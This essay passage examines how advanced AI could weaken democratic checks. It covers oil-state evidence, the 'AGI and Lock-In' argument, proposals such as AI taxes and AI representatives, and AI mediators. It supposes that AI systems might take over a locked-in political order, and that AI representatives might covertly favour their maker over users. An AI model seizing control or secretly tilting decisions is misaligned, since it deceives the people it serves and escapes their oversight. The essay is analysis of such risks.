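There is only mixed evidence that rulers listen less to their citizens when they don't need their taxes. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 article and found no such effect. Norway has enormous oil income and is among the most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. If so, a country that already has strong courts and honest elections may keep them after AI ends the state's dependence on its people's wages.

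Votes are harder to judge. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. So people can keep political influence without being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if a government cancelled their right to vote. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

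Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real dependence, but they can't show how fast the levers of democratic control would fail or whether strong institutions would outlast the conditions that produced them. In the worst case, a government whose courts and elections were already weak would automate its security forces, and could then lose an election without any practical need to leave office.

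### The lock-in argument

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take the argument much further in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They conclude that AI that could do all the work people do would make it technically feasible for a political order to last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Their reasoning starts from the causes that have ended political orders in the past. Rulers die, and their successors want something else. Officials gradually reinterpret the founding rules. Subjects rebel, or a foreign power invades. Finnveden and co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove each cause in turn:

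- An institution could store its aims digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that nothing is lost over time.
- AI systems that understand those aims could apply them to new situations. If a later system drifted, the institution could compare it with a stored original, or restart the original.
- AI workers and soldiers loyal to the institution would have no reason to rebel.
- If the institution had overwhelming military power, nobody outside it could overthrow it.

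A simple calculation shows why removing these causes matters so much. If an order has the same chance *p* of ending every year, then

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a political order had a 3% chance of ending each year, a figure invented for illustration, it would have about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the order would have a 99% chance of lasting a century and a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

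This claim is about what would be possible, and the conditions are demanding. The AI systems would have to pursue the stated aims reliably for longer than anyone could test them. If developers cannot achieve that, the order might drift or collapse, or the AI systems might take it over, which would do little to help the people living under it. The order would also need to dominate the world. As long as several powers compete, each has to keep adapting, and a government that froze its rules could fall behind.

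Another objection is that the people setting up such an order would have to agree on what to preserve, and a coalition of governments with different values might prefer to leave most questions open. Permanence also need not be bad, and Finnveden and co-authors do not assume that lock-in would be harmful. An order could in principle lock in very little, such as a ban on world conquest and everyone's right to change the other rules. But any mistake in the permanent part could not be corrected later.

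Historical evidence gives some comfort, though less than it first appears. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* uses V-Dem data on 202 countries and finds that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after allowing for historical composition. It explains reversals partly by a backlash against concentrated power. But every autocracy in the data relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, who could take part in that backlash. Rulers who depended on people have found it hard to make their power permanent, and Finnveden and co-authors ask what would happen without that dependence.

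### Proposals for keeping influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Besides measuring it, they suggest limiting what AI may decide or own, taxing AI profits, strengthening democracy and giving people AI representatives. Governments and researchers have tried measures similar to several of these on a small scale.

| Proposal | Nearest thing anyone has tried | Main weakness |
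|---|---|---|
| Human control of important decisions | EU law since 2018 restricts fully automated decisions about people | An official may approve the AI's answer without thinking |
| Taxing AI profits and sharing the money | Alaska has paid residents from an oil fund since 1982 | The governor halved the payment in 2016 |
| Faster, more representative democracy | Taiwan used an online opinion-mapping tool to help write its rules for Uber | The government decides whether to listen |
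| AI representatives for citizens | Experiments with AI mediators | No one has given them a formal role |

Alaska's fund is the most instructive example because it is roughly what many people propose for AI. Residents received substantial payments for decades, but the amount remained a political decision, so they depended on the state much as people living on an AI income would.

Another proposal is to build AI systems that can refuse orders as soldiers can. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that governments and AI companies build systems that obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. In a published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This could preserve the most endangered check on power. But a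 government able to retrain the system could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas Yoon would have had to persuade his soldiers one unit at a time.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that preparation for recovery must begin before the failure. For instance, before a ministry lets AI run its benefits system, parliament could require a tested way of running the system without the AI's supplier.

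People already have better means of regaining lost influence than of reversing warming. The newer methods of carbon removal would have to grow thousands of times larger to return warming to 1.5°C. Elections, courts and unions already operate at full scale in many countries, and people have used them successfully within the last three years. If AI disabled these institutions, people would need substitutes, and most of those are still pilots or proposals.

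### Using AI to win influence back

Some people expect AI to strengthen citizens as well as governments. It could read a 900-page bill overnight for a local campaign group, help a tenant challenge an official decision, or find the points on which a divided town agrees. The last of these has some experimental support. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, reporting the results in *Science* in 2024. The system read each person's opinion and drafted a statement for the group. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

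If such tools became good and cheap, people might organise faster, and a citizen without money could get advice as good as a minister's. Kulveit and colleagues include AI representatives among their proposals because people acting alone may be too slow to keep up with AI-run institutions.

An obvious objection is that people who fear losing influence to AI would be trusting AI to get it back. The company that supplied a citizen's AI representative might also supply the government's. A representative that slightly favored its maker over its user could shift millions of decisions in the same direction, and the users might never notice. The mediator has this problem too, because whoever drafts the group's statement can influence what the group appears to think.

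The reply is strongest where people cannot check an AI system's work. If a system tells a campaign group that a clause on page 640 abolishes the right of appeal, somebody can read the clause. But if it negotiates with a thousand other systems and reports that it got the best deal available, its user has to trust it. Citizens can reduce the danger by comparing answers from rival suppliers' systems, or from ones they run themselves, though this helps little if all the systems share the same fault. It is therefore safest to start with tools whose results people can verify, and these are most useful while people can still act on what they find through courts and elections.
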